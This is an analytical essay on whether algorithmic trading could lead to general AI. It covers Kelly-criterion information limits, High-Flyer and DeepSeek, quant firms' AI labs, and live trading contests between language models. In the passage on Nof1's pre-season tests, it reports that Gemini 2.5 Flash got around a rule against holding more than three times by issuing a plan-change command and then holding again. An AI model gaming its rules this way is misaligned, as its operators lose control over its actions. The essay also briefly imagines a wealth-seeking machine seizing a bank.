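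The last clue is what Tyler calls the core problem. He thinks a machine will not be superintelligent until it designs machines better than people do. Once an intelligent machine can design other intelligent machines, most of the work is done, and progress should speed up because people no longer hold it back. He compares the task to that of a compiler, which turns a programmer's instructions into code a machine can run. The designing machine would start from a much more general description of a problem and produce the circuits or code to solve it. From this point of view, Tyler says, playing Go and the stock market are "mostly distractions".

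He admits that the clues conflict. Trading makes money but leads only indirectly to the goal, while work on compilers leads there more directly but produces something very hard to sell. He expects money to decide which organisation succeeds, and the other two clues to influence its approach. He finds it hard to imagine a superintelligence arising in a government department, so he favours companies, ranking search companies first, stock market traders second and large conglomerates third. He introduced the idea of a driving problem, but he did not think trading was the most likely one.

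Trading also has less of a speed advantage than it might seem to. A program can replay ten years of prices in minutes, but the recorded prices do not react to its orders, as real ones would. Developers also reuse the same ten years to test many strategies. If they test 1,000 useless strategies and keep each one whose results had at most a 5 percent chance of occurring by luck, they will keep about 50. To find out which strategies work, they have to wait for new prices, which arrive only in real time.

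Companies now sell general models mainly for computer work, including programming, so a developer no longer has to choose between a product that sells and one that helps with the core problem of designing machines. This makes trading less necessary as a source of money and strengthens Tyler's own reason for calling it a distraction.

### Whether narrow projects become broad

Tyler argues in *On General Machine Intelligence Strategies* that search, trading and surveillance are narrow problems, but that excelling at them requires broad intelligence. This is his reply to the possible objection that a company with a specific mission would build a specialised machine. He compares such a company's project to a wedge, which needs a narrow tip to get in and becomes broad later.

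The comparison explains why a company might start with a narrow problem, but not why its system would broaden. Deep Blue succeeded at a narrow problem and never became anything but a chess computer. For a system to broaden, its problem has to keep rewarding additional kinds of knowledge, and chess rewards only knowledge of the game. Whether trading rewards more depends partly on a question about information that has a mathematical answer.

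Tyler also argues that machines have spread by doing what human brains do badly, such as remembering huge amounts of data. In this argument, a search or trading machine would fill a role that no person could, so it would not have to compete with cheap human labour while it was still immature. The argument fits a search engine better than a trading program, which competes with people from its first order and loses money to the better traders.

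### The market as a single mind

Tyler gives trading more credit in *The Awakening Marketplace*, an essay that compares a "super librarian" built by a search company, a "super security" machine built by a government and a "super trader". The problem driving the super trader scenario is how to allocate the world's financial resources. People and programs already work on this together by deciding what to buy and sell. Programs handle the easier decisions and gradually take over the harder ones. Eventually, "a huge and collectively very smart AI" spread across many countries does most of the work.

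The essay offers several reasons to take this scenario seriously:

- Money already works as a single number that determines who gets access to resources, so a designer doesn't have to invent a goal.
- The work pays well. The mathematician James Simons, who used computers to trade, earned an estimated 2.8 billion dollars in 2007.
- Allocating money well requires a sophisticated understanding of the world.
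- Traders compete constantly, and profit depends on seeing an opportunity before others do.
- A network of traders can use computers in many countries. A secret government machine could not do this so easily, and a librarian that has to answer questions immediately could not wait for a slow network.

The essay treats programming as an implementation detail, because the programs must still do something useful. It does so even though a future machine would have to be an excellent programmer to improve itself, which might seem to call for a "super programmer" scenario as well. The essay's position is hard to reconcile with Tyler's view that designing machines is the core problem and that trading is a distraction.

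The essay also discusses the dangers of choosing the wrong goal. A machine that sought only wealth might take control of a bank and print money. One that sought gold might dig up the planet, although the price of gold would collapse long before it finished. Rewarding the machine for the value of a complete collection of the world's assets would reduce the danger, but such a collection would be hard to draw up. The essay still presents a distributed market as more promising than a military AI, because the market might benefit more than a small minority.

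In this scenario, the general intelligence is the whole market rather than one trading program. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, supports part of this idea in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), which describes a financial market as an information processing system. Each trader only wants to make a profit, but their trades together produce prices that reflect much more information than any one trader has. Hall suggests that markets outperform individuals because each person can take in only so much. He also suspects that if neural networks replaced human traders and developers settled on one best design, the traders would become more alike and the market less able to absorb shocks. On his account, a market of machines might process more data but lose some of the diversity that makes markets intelligent.

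Processing information is also not enough for general intelligence. A market produces prices and moves money between owners. Its participants choose goals, look for information and try something else when a plan fails, but the market itself doesn't. Incentives can also lead people to do clever work for a system that isn't clever itself. Bitcoin's software follows simple rules, but companies designed specialised chips to earn the coins it pays out. If machines come to make most trades, prices may become more accurate without the market or any machine becoming more generally intelligent.

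### What a private wire is worth to a gambler

A trading system is more likely to become general if broader knowledge keeps bringing in more money. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) gives the standard result on the value of knowledge to a gambler. Kelly imagined a gambler with a private wire that delivers the results of baseball games before other people learn them. The teams are evenly matched, so a winning bet doubles the money staked.

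If the wire is always right, the gambler should bet everything and will double his money each time. Now suppose that the wire is right with probability q and wrong with probability p. Betting everything still gives the highest average result, but the average comes from a tiny chance of an enormous fortune, and a gambler who carries on will eventually lose everything. Kelly therefore had him stake a fixed fraction of his money, f, on every game. In the long run his money grows at the rate

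G = q × log₂(1 + f) + p × log₂(1 − f)

A rate of 1 means that the money doubles with every bet. The fraction that gives the fastest growth is f = q − p, and with that fraction the rate becomes

G = 1 + q × log₂ q + p × log₂ p

This formula also gives how many bits of information each message on the wire carries about the result, so the best possible growth rate equals that number.

If the wire is right 60 percent of the time, the gambler should stake 0.6 − 0.4, or 20 percent of his money. The formula gives 1 + 0.6 × (−0.737) + 0.4 × (−1.322), or 0.029 bits. Since 2^0.029 is 1.02, his money grows by about 2 percent per bet. In ten typical bets he wins six and loses four, which turns 100 dollars into 100 × 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or 122 dollars. If he staked 40 percent instead, he would slowly lose money, even with an equally accurate wire.

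| How often the wire is right | Information per bet (bits) | Best stake | Growth per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | nothing | 0% |
| 51% | 0.0003 | 2% | 0.02% |
| 60% | 0.029 | 20% | 2% |
| 70% | 0.119 | 40% | 8.6% |
| 90% | 0.531 | 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 1 | everything | 100% |

Small advantages become valuable because winnings can be reinvested. A web tutorial, *The Kelly Criterion*, considers a player with 100 dollars who can make the 60/40 bet 300 times. If she stakes one dollar each time, she can expect to make 60 dollars. If she stakes a fifth of her money each time and wins 180 of the bets, she ends up with about 42,000 dollars. No casino would let her continue that long. Markets also limit winnings, because a large order moves the price against the trader, so even someone who knew tomorrow's prices could not earn an unlimited amount.

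In Kelly's result, a channel's value to a gambler depends on how much it reveals about the outcome, not on its bandwidth. A wire that carried a full video of each game would help no more than one that sent only the winner's name. The value also depends on whether other people have the same information, because the odds already reflect what everyone knows. Kelly points out that if the odds on some outcome are too generous, people bet on it until the odds fall, and he thinks something similar probably happens in stock market speculation.

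A stock market has many possible outcomes and no posted odds, but the result still holds as an upper limit. Barron and Cover proved in *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information* that each bit of information at most doubles an investor's wealth. The Stanford research page *portfolio theory* adds that investors get the full benefit only if the market works like a horse race, in which only one outcome pays.

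### How little a price forecast reveals

Daily price changes are very hard to predict, and a forecast can be useful while explaining only a tiny share of them. Suppose a forecast explains 0.1 percent of the variance in a share's daily returns, which means that its R², the measure used for the maps in Llama-2, is 0.001. If forecasts and returns both follow a bell curve and have a linear relationship, the information in each forecast is

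I = −½ × log₂(1 − R²) = −½ × log₂(0.999) = 0.0007 bits

Such a forecast gets the direction of the price right about 51 percent of the time. That figure is approximate because it assumes returns follow a bell curve, and real returns have more extreme days than that, but the forecast would still be weak under a more realistic curve.

The forecast could still make its owner rich. Under Barron and Cover's limit, 0.0007 bits can add at most 0.05 percent to the investor's wealth per day, which compounds to about 13 percent over 250 trading days. Trading costs would cancel some or all of that gain, but an investment firm with a billion dollars would pay a lot for even a few percent.

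A learning system gets much less out of the same prices. With n days of data, chance alone produces correlations of around 1/√n between a useless forecast and the returns. The real forecast has a correlation of √0.001, or 0.032. The system needs about 4,000 days of data, or 16 years of trading, for that to be twice a typical chance correlation, and by then the market may have changed.

Text has far more structure to learn from than prices do. In English, knowing the preceding letters removes more than three bits of uncertainty about the next letter, around 5,000 times as much as the price forecast removes about a day's return. A system that studies thousands of shares every minute has much more data, but shares tend to move together, so they don't provide thousands of independent examples. A program that started with random weights and saw only prices could learn very little about wars, weather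 or shipping.

### Why wider inputs pay

A trader's best way to escape this limit is to look at something other than prices. If X is the outcome, Y is what the trader already knows and Z is a new source of data, then

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y)

The last term is the information that Z adds about the outcome for someone who already has Y. It can't be negative, so an additional channel never reduces the best possible growth rate, leaving aside the channel's cost. It can be zero, for example when Z is news of a strike that the share price already reflects.

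Competition makes new information channels more valuable, because old ones lose value as rivals start using them. Kashyap (2019), in *Imitation in the Imitation Game*, adapts a line from Lewis Carroll to say that investment firms must process as much data as they can just to stay in business, and twice as much to make a profit. He thinks the answers to trading problems can come from any field, including physics, biology and psychology, and recommends that trading programs collect information with no obvious link to finance, as a curious child would. Traders also change the market by acting on their predictions, so they must keep revising those predictions.

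This is good support for the idea that trading rewards broad knowledge, but weaker support for the idea that it produces general intelligence, because a firm can use a new kind of data without making its system much more general. For example, to estimate a supermarket's sales from satellite photographs, the firm needs only a program that counts the cars outside. Kashyap himself notes that a trading program could take in only a series of numbers and put out only "buy", "sell" or "hold". Such a program could be given more inputs and still do only one thing, like the self-driving car with many sensors.

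Together, the two calculations favour starting from an existing general system over training one on prices. A firm that wanted a program to understand the news would do better to take a language model already trained on text, which contains far more to learn than prices do, and adapt it to trading. That is a reason to expect financial firms to adopt general systems soon after someone builds them.

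### Using a general intelligence to trade first

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, writes that the financial markets would be the easiest way to make money quickly from a superhuman AI, "almost by definition". In the same post, quoted in gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026), he concludes that the first laboratory to develop one would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as possible, which "beats charging for API access" (selling other companies the use of the model). If he is right, traders who kept losing to an unknown rival might be the first people outside the laboratory to notice. But Mollick doesn't claim that trading would have produced the AI.

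"Almost by definition" is too strong. An AI that was better than people at every mental task would also be better at trading, but its earnings would depend on how much information its data contained about future prices. Better reasoning can't add to that information, just as it can't help a player guess the toss of a fair coin. A superhuman AI might find a great deal in public documents that people miss, or it might find that much of what moves prices can't yet be known.

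A laboratory that kept its model secret would also need a lot of money to trade with, and its investors would want to know what they were paying for. The size of its trades would limit its profits, because large orders move prices and reveal that someone has information other traders lack. Selling the model doesn't have this limit, since one customer's use of it to write software doesn't make it less useful to the next. Mollick's argument is most convincing for a short period, when a laboratory has a clear lead and needs money quickly.

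### Objections to the trading route

People concerned about AI risk have debated whether algorithmic trading is a more realistic danger than the hypothetical machine that makes paperclips. A realistic example must use the most advanced AI and be prone to dangerous failures. Trading might fit, since its goal is a single number and programs can place orders faster than anyone can check them. Most of the objections are to the idea that a trading system would itself become generally intelligent.

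Speed is one obstacle, because high-frequency traders compete to respond within thousandths of a second or less, which is too fast for a large neural network to work through a problem. However, a large model can run slowly in the background and adjust, or even design, the simple programs that place the orders. Hall says he understands that firms already use deep learning to find trading signals, which they then put into more traditional algorithms that are easier to predict. This answers the objection, but a model that designs trading programs is practising something close to Tyler's core problem rather than trading itself, and it could learn as much by designing programs for other purposes.

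Slower trading is difficult for a different reason: the competition includes some of the best human forecasters in the world. *The Awakening Marketplace* counts competition as an advantage, because it keeps pushing traders to improve. In Hall's account, investors move their money to whoever performs best, so a neural network that outperformed people would attract more money, and human traders would leave the market. This has already happened in the fastest kind of trading. When Hall started his career, people raced to respond to American employment figures, and he thinks no sensible person would now try to profit that way.

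But a beginner learns poorly from strong rivals. The better they are, the closer prices come to Kelly's fair odds, and the fewer profitable trades are left for anyone else to find. AlphaZero always had an opponent at its own level because it played itself, and the XLand program discarded games that were too hard to learn from. A market doesn't adjust its difficulty to suit a learner. To find out how far skill alone can take a program, *The Limits of AI Trading* (Dou, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) studies a trader that uses reinforcement learning but has no better information than its human rivals and is too small to move prices. The humans receive private signals and reason about how the program will behave. This setup is sensible because a program that wins through faster data or more money has not shown that it is more intelligent.

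Another objection is that trading is a poor use for a very capable agent. The largest fortunes usually come from starting a company around an important new product, which a program that can only buy and sell shares can't do. It might eventually learn to influence companies through their share prices, but it would need to understand the world extremely well before that was worthwhile. Its owners could let it hire people, sign contracts and develop products, but it would then be an agent that runs businesses, and its wider abilities would come from the actions they had added. Similarly, Silver and colleagues' pebble collector could found a company only because it wasn't limited to picking up pebbles.

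A final doubt is whether even an extremely good trading system would change the world much. More accurate prices would help investors, but they would hardly compare with the industrial revolution. To have an effect on that scale, the system would need abilities far beyond trading, and its developers would have to miss them or ignore the danger. Supporters of the argument can reply that the developers need not misjudge anything. If every improvement makes more money than it costs, it may never be profitable for the firm to stop or to spend more on safety. This explains why a firm might keep investing in a dangerous system, but it still depends on the system becoming general. Higher profits alone would not bring that about, because the firm could also raise them by cutting its trading costs, borrowing more money or buying a faster connection to the exchange.

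## What trading firms and trading models have shown

The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer is the clearest case so far of a trading firm that went on to build general AI models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was convinced as a student in 2008 that AI would change the world. He tried several other fields before he succeeded in finance, according to Yu Lili's interview with him, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). High-Flyer opened in 2015 as a quantitative fund, which uses programs to find statistical patterns and choose trades. By 2021 it managed about 100 billion yuan, or roughly 14 billion dollars.

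The fund bought computing power long before it had a language model to train. In 2015 it had about 100 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most neural networks run on, and in 2019 it had about 1,000. Its first supercomputer cost about 200 million yuan. The second cost a billion yuan and had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, a number that many people in the industry considered the minimum for training a large language model from scratch. By one count, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs in 2023.

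High-Flyer announced DeepSeek in May 2023 as a separate company. The fund financed the work from its research budget and lent DeepSeek some of its first staff. Liang had talked to venture capitalists but thought they would be reluctant to pay for basic research, because they wanted products to sell as soon as possible.

He told Yu that the language models were "not directly related to quants or finance". When she asked whether High-Flyer had bought the chips to predict prices, he replied that purely quantitative investing would have needed only a few of them, and that the main motive was curiosity about what AI could do. A founder who is hiring researchers has reason to say this, but DeepSeek later released its models for anyone to use, which fits his account.

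### What trading gave DeepSeek

High-Flyer's history supports the claim that trading can pay for research on general intelligence. It is weak evidence that a trading program could itself become general, because DeepSeek's models learned from text and from problems with checkable answers, not from buying and selling. Trading was not DeepSeek's driving problem by Tyler's definition, since it paid for the work without directing it. High-Flyer did provide DeepSeek with engineers and experience of running thousands of chips. Liang said his researchers had wondered whether methods that describe financial markets might apply more broadly, but he didn't claim they had found any.

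According to The Business Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang's funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026), High-Flyer's funds returned an average of 56.6 percent in 2025, and an investment director at another firm estimated that those returns could have earned High-Flyer more than 700 million dollars in fees. The article compares that sum with the reported budget of under 6 million dollars for DeepSeek's best-known model, a figure that some rivals doubt. The budget can't include the price of the chips, because High-Flyer's second supercomputer alone cost over 20 times as much.

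There is no sign that DeepSeek's models were first used for anything important in trading, which is where Mollick would expect a superhuman AI to be used first. DeepSeek gave its models away and sells access to them, rather than keeping them secret. High-Flyer's return in 2025 was far above the 35 percent average for Chinese quantitative funds with similar strategies, but a rival, Ningbo Lingjun, made over 70 percent. A hidden general intelligence isn't needed to explain one good year in a booming market.

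ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* discusses leaked minutes of a four-hour meeting in which Liang gave investors his more recent views. He told them that general intelligence will come from models that keep learning on their own instead of depending on data that people have selected and labelled. He admitted that his team does not yet know how to build such models. He called world models "irrelevant" to higher intelligence, and expects AI systems that can improve themselves to work out how to control bodies later. This is close to the opposite of what Brooks and LeCun believe, and it gives no special role to trading. Liang was presenting a plan to people whose money he wanted, and DeepSeek has not shown that it works.

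### Research inside other trading firms

Other firms have put some of their profits into AI research without founding a general AI company. *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs*, an October 2026 article in The Business Times, lists XTX Markets, JPMorgan Chase, Hudson River Trading, Optiver and Capital Fund Management as firms with their own AI labs. Capital Fund Management's lab has a mathematics professor, two full-time researchers and a rotating group of postdoctoral researchers, none of whom has to produce trading models. G-Research, a London firm, funds 43 doctoral students at British universities. It does not expect their work to be useful in finance, but hopes the funding will make it better known among people it might hire.

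These firms also buy a lot of computing power. McMurray compared what firms claim on their websites and in job advertisements in *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*. XTX Markets claims over 25,000 GPUs, and Jane Street, an American trading firm, claims tens of thousands. Jane Street has reportedly signed contracts worth a combined $19 billion with the cloud computing companies CoreWeave and Crusoe. Outsiders can't easily check how many GPUs the firms have or what they use them for.

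Liang's remark that a trading firm needs only a few chips now looks out of date. One reason is that firms feed their models more than prices. McMurray says that data such as satellite images are messy and hard to fit into a trading model, so firms use language models, including some they train themselves, to look for useful signals in them. This agrees with Kelly's result that a new channel is valuable if it adds information about the outcome. Part of a trading firm's work therefore now resembles that of an AI laboratory, though for a much narrower purpose.

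Jane Street has published one detailed example. Most of its models take in a stream of market events and predict a price. In Jane Street's *Can you use autoregressive diffusion to generate market data?* (2026), James Somers describes how a summer intern named Kavish instead built a model that generates the events themselves, using four years of data on American shares. The model worked in steps:

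1. One network summarised the events so far.
2. A small additional network used the summary to choose whether the next event would be a trade or a change in the best price on offer.
3. Another network generated the event's remaining details, such as its price and the time since the last event.
4. The program added the new event to the record and started again.

Kavish took the design from research on generating images. For the third step, flow matching, the method that many robot models use to produce movements, worked much better than an older method. But the results were still poor, because flow matching treats prices and times as smooth quantities. Real traders often improve on the best price by exactly one tick, the smallest step the exchange allows, and rarely by two, and orders tend to arrive in bursts around whole-number times. Market data is therefore partly smooth, like video, and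 partly discrete, like text. We can learn little from an intern's project about the models Jane Street trades with, which the firm has good reason to keep secret.

Secrecy limits what outsiders can conclude about these firms. Charles Martinez, who runs G-Research's academic outreach, told The Business Times that a researcher at OpenAI can describe what he did, while one at a trading firm can say only that he did something. Public evidence can't rule out that some firm has a trading system with surprisingly broad abilities, but secrecy alone is no reason to believe that one does.

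### Six models with 10,000 dollars each

Public trials avoid the problem of secrecy and test whether general models can already trade. The best known is Alpha Arena, which the American research company Nof1 started on 18 October 2025. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, six language models each received 10,000 dollars of real money to trade on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, for 16 days. They could bet on the rise or fall of six cryptocurrencies, including bitcoin. They could also use leverage, which lets a trader hold a position worth several times the money in the account.

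Every two or three minutes, each model received recent prices, trading volumes, standard indicators calculated from them, and the state of its account. It then chose whether to buy, sell, hold or close a position, and how much to stake. It also had to give a short reason, a confidence score and a plan for closing the position. Its goal was to make as much money as possible. All six models had the same instructions, and nobody intervened. They received no news, could not search the web and had no record of their earlier observations and actions.

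One trade by Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how much leverage magnified gains and losses. With about 10,260 dollars in its account, the model bought 0.62 bitcoin at 108,026 dollars each, a position worth almost 67,000 dollars. It planned to sell at 111,000 dollars, or at 106,361 if the price fell. Over nearly 16 hours it reviewed the position 443 times and held each time, until the price reached 111,000 dollars. The 2.8 percent rise in bitcoin increased the account by about 18 percent before fees. A fall of 1.5 percent would have reduced the account by 10 percent.

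Nof1 wrote its description before the season ended. The final balances come from its founder, Jay Azhang, in standings reproduced by ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*:

| Model | Final balance | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | $5,445 | −46% |
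| Grok 4 (xAI) | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models lost about 30 percent of the money. Reports of the results conflict, and ForkLog notes that the figures on Nof1's website were worse than Azhang's. The software company iWeaver, for example, gives Claude's loss as 31 percent. Some reports differ because the standings changed quickly. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* (2025), written while the season was running, reports that DeepSeek was leading with a gain of 46 percent.

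Nof1's tests before the season may be more informative than the ranking. The models traded too often, and fees wiped out their small gains, so Nof1 rewrote the instructions to encourage fewer, larger trades. Several models misread a list of prices that ran from newest to oldest, even though a note explained the order. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got around a rule against holding more than three times in a row by issuing a command to change its plan and then holding again. Such failures to read and follow instructions would cause trouble in many jobs besides trading.

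The trial also made poor use of what the models had learned from text, because it gave them only numbers. Azhang acknowledged that language models handle numerical data badly and that Nof1 had deliberately put them in a difficult position.

### Shares, currencies and options

In Nof1's next round, eight models traded American technology shares and were given a wider range of information. They took part in four contests lasting two weeks, with 10,000 dollars per contest. In one contest they had to trade defensively, and in another they could see how their rivals were doing. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that the models lost about a third of the money overall and made a profit in only 6 of the 32 results. According to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025), Grok 4.20 made money in all four contests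 and gained 12 percent on average, which means the other seven models made a profit in only 2 of their 28 results.

Grok's four profits are not four separate pieces of evidence, because the contests covered the same two weeks and the same kind of shares. A model that happened to favour the right companies could have done well in all of them.

The University of Hong Kong ran a longer trial with more money. Starting in April 2026, ten models each managed 100,000 dollars for six weeks, trading currencies, an American share index and precious metals. They had the same data, tools and access to leverage, and chose their own strategies. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports results from a 9.9 percent gain for Alibaba's Qwen to a 15.1 percent loss for DeepSeek. Models that traded more did not reliably earn more. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made over 1,000 trades,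 while Qwen made between 500 and 800.

These results did not fully match the models' scores on the school's earlier tests of reasoning. The researchers conclude that exams with fixed answers are no longer enough to evaluate models that act on their own. Yu, Li and You (2025) had made a similar case in *LiveTradeBench*, a trading test for language models. They argue that quizzes, mathematics problems and even web tasks measure isolated reasoning because their settings lack real change or uncertainty. Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) add in *When Agents Trade* that most studies of AI trading cover few assets and short periods and rely on unverified data. Their test, Agent Market Arena, runs continuously in several markets.

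Luck is a simpler explanation for a mismatch between trading results and reasoning scores. If luck decides most of the trading results, they will not match reasoning scores or even the same models' results in the next trial. DeepSeek came second in the first Alpha Arena and last in Hong Kong. The versions and markets were different, so this comparison proves nothing by itself, but consistent rankings would make a lasting talent for trading more plausible.

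Some tests are even smaller. In *LiveOption* (2026), language models traded options, which are contracts that give their owner the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. Individual results cover only eight to ten trades. One Qwen model made money on two of nine trades in one set and five of nine in another, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

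Investors often measure a trader's skill with the Sharpe ratio:

S = average yearly return above a safe investment / standard deviation of yearly returns

Suppose a trader earns 5 percent a year more than a savings account on average, and her yearly returns typically vary by 10 percentage points around that average. Her Sharpe ratio is 0.5, which is modest but would still be valuable to an investor. Over T years, good and bad luck partly cancel out, and the typical effect of luck on her average return shrinks to 10/√T points. Her skill will be twice as large as this when

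T = (2 / S)² = (2 / 0.5)² = 16 years

That is 192 months. The wait is shorter for better traders:

| Sharpe ratio | Months until skill is twice the typical effect of luck |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 192 |
| 1 | 48 |
| 2 | 12 |
| 2.8 | 6 |

The Business Times reports a ratio of 2.8 for the funds run by High-Flyer's chief executive, Simon Lu, in 2025. The article prints it as a percentage, but the ratio has no unit. It was the best among large Chinese quantitative funds, and choosing the top performer afterwards also selects for luck. Lu's funds also bet only on rising shares, and such funds generally did well that year, so part of the ratio came from the market.

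By the same formula, a trader would need a Sharpe ratio of about 9.6 for a 16-day trial to detect skill, or about 5.9 for a six-week trial. A trader with exactly the required ratio would still pass only half the time, because bad luck is as likely as good. A trader with no skill has about a 2 percent chance of passing. With ten such traders, the chance that at least one passes rises to about 20 percent, so a trial with many models needs a stricter standard for its winner.

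Luck alone could explain the whole range of results in Hong Kong. Among ten traders with no skill, the gap between the best and the worst is on average about 3.1 times the standard deviation of their returns. The actual gap was 25 percentage points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 8.1 points over six weeks, or about 24 points over a year. An account that holds a major currency with threefold leverage can easily vary that much. The models may still have differed in skill, but the trial can't show that they did.

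More trades help only if they are separate bets. If every bet wins or loses the same amount, a trader who is right 60 percent of the time needs about 100 bets before her record can be told apart from coin tossing by the same standard, and one who is right 51 percent of the time needs about 10,000. A firm that makes thousands of small, unrelated trades a day could make that many within weeks. But Claude's 443 decisions to hold bitcoin amounted to a single bet, and trading six cryptocurrencies that rise and fall together amounts to far fewer than six separate bets.

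The losses deserve a little more weight than the rankings. An AI blog called Flat Circle followed 11 trading contests, and Business Standard reports that every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. Fees add up with every trade, so the harm from overtrading shows up sooner than the benefit of a small skill. The models in a contest also tend to lose together when the market turns, so their results are not independent tests. Together, the contests suggest that the models of 2025 and early 2026 had no large advantage in trading when they worked alone. Both Alpha Arena rounds and the Hong Kong trial took place before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

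### Which way abilities have moved

So far, abilities have moved mostly from general AI to trading. Language models read news for quantitative firms and draft memos for hedge funds, though Business Standard notes that the firms still keep a person involved when real money is at stake. Azhang thinks a language model needs sophisticated software and data around it to have even a chance of making money. Optiver's *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* describes how a trader at the firm gave language models the exam its interns take. He found them surprisingly good at the basics, such as working out prices in simple scenarios. They had learned these skills without practice in a market.

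Trading firms have supplied general AI with money, chips and people. High-Flyer lent staff to DeepSeek, some employees of Hudson River Trading have left for OpenAI, and some from the hedge fund Two Sigma have gone to Anthropic. A few Google DeepMind scientists have moved to trading firms. No firm has publicly shown that learning to trade made a program better at anything else.

The trials could not have shown it either, because the models were already fully trained and had little chance to learn from trading. In the first Alpha Arena, they could not even look back at their earlier decisions. Yet markets may be a good place for models to develop the ability to keep learning, which Liang says is missing, because markets change as traders act on their predictions. Alex Davies, the chief technology officer of Jump Trading, contrasts this with translation, since nobody makes a language harder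 in order to confuse a program.

Researchers could test this by making two copies of a language model and training both to trade with reinforcement learning, one on real market records and the other on the same records with the days shuffled. They would then test both on unfamiliar games or planning problems whose rules change partway through. If the copy trained on real records adapted faster, that would be the first public evidence that learning to trade builds skills that carry over to other tasks. If the two did equally well, any improvement over the original model would have come from the extra training rather than from anything about markets.
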